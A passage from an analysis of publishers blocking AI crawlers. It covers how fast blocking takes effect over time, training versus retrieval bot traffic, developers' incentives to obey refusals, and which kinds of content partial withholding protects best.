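One argument for blocking is that old copies become outdated. A newspaper that has published steadily since 2008 and began blocking effectively in 2023 will have withheld a sixth of its articles by 2026 and half by 2038. The newest articles also matter most for retrieval, which is growing faster than training. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that training crawls fell by about 15 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by retrieval bots rose by about 33 per cent. Training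 crawlers still made up 67.5 per cent of AI traffic in figures Fortune (2026) published in July, but their share is shrinking. Old copies remain useful for training, though, so this argument applies more to a newspaper than to a novelist whose book is already in circulation.

Large developers also have more to lose than small ones, because journalists and researchers watch their crawlers and publishers can sue them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers obeyed a full refusal in both experiments. Most people use products from a handful of companies, so if those companies obeyed refusals and also turned down copies from suppliers, a new article would stay out of most AI answers.

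Blocking also makes scraping harder and more expensive. A student who wants a few thousand articles may give up when the server returns errors, and a start-up may decide that a licence is easier than renting proxies. A rich developer can afford the proxies if it is willing to risk a lawsuit. Blocking does not hinder a developer who can download the same article from Common Crawl or find it on another site.

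Partial withholding works best for material that is new, changes often or has always been behind a login, and that other sites can't easily replace, such as live election results and specialist medical databases. A local newspaper can protect its future reporting fairly well if it blocks CCBot and scrapers before publication and few people repost its articles. Blocking does much less to protect a national news story that every rival will summarise, or a popular article from 2019.
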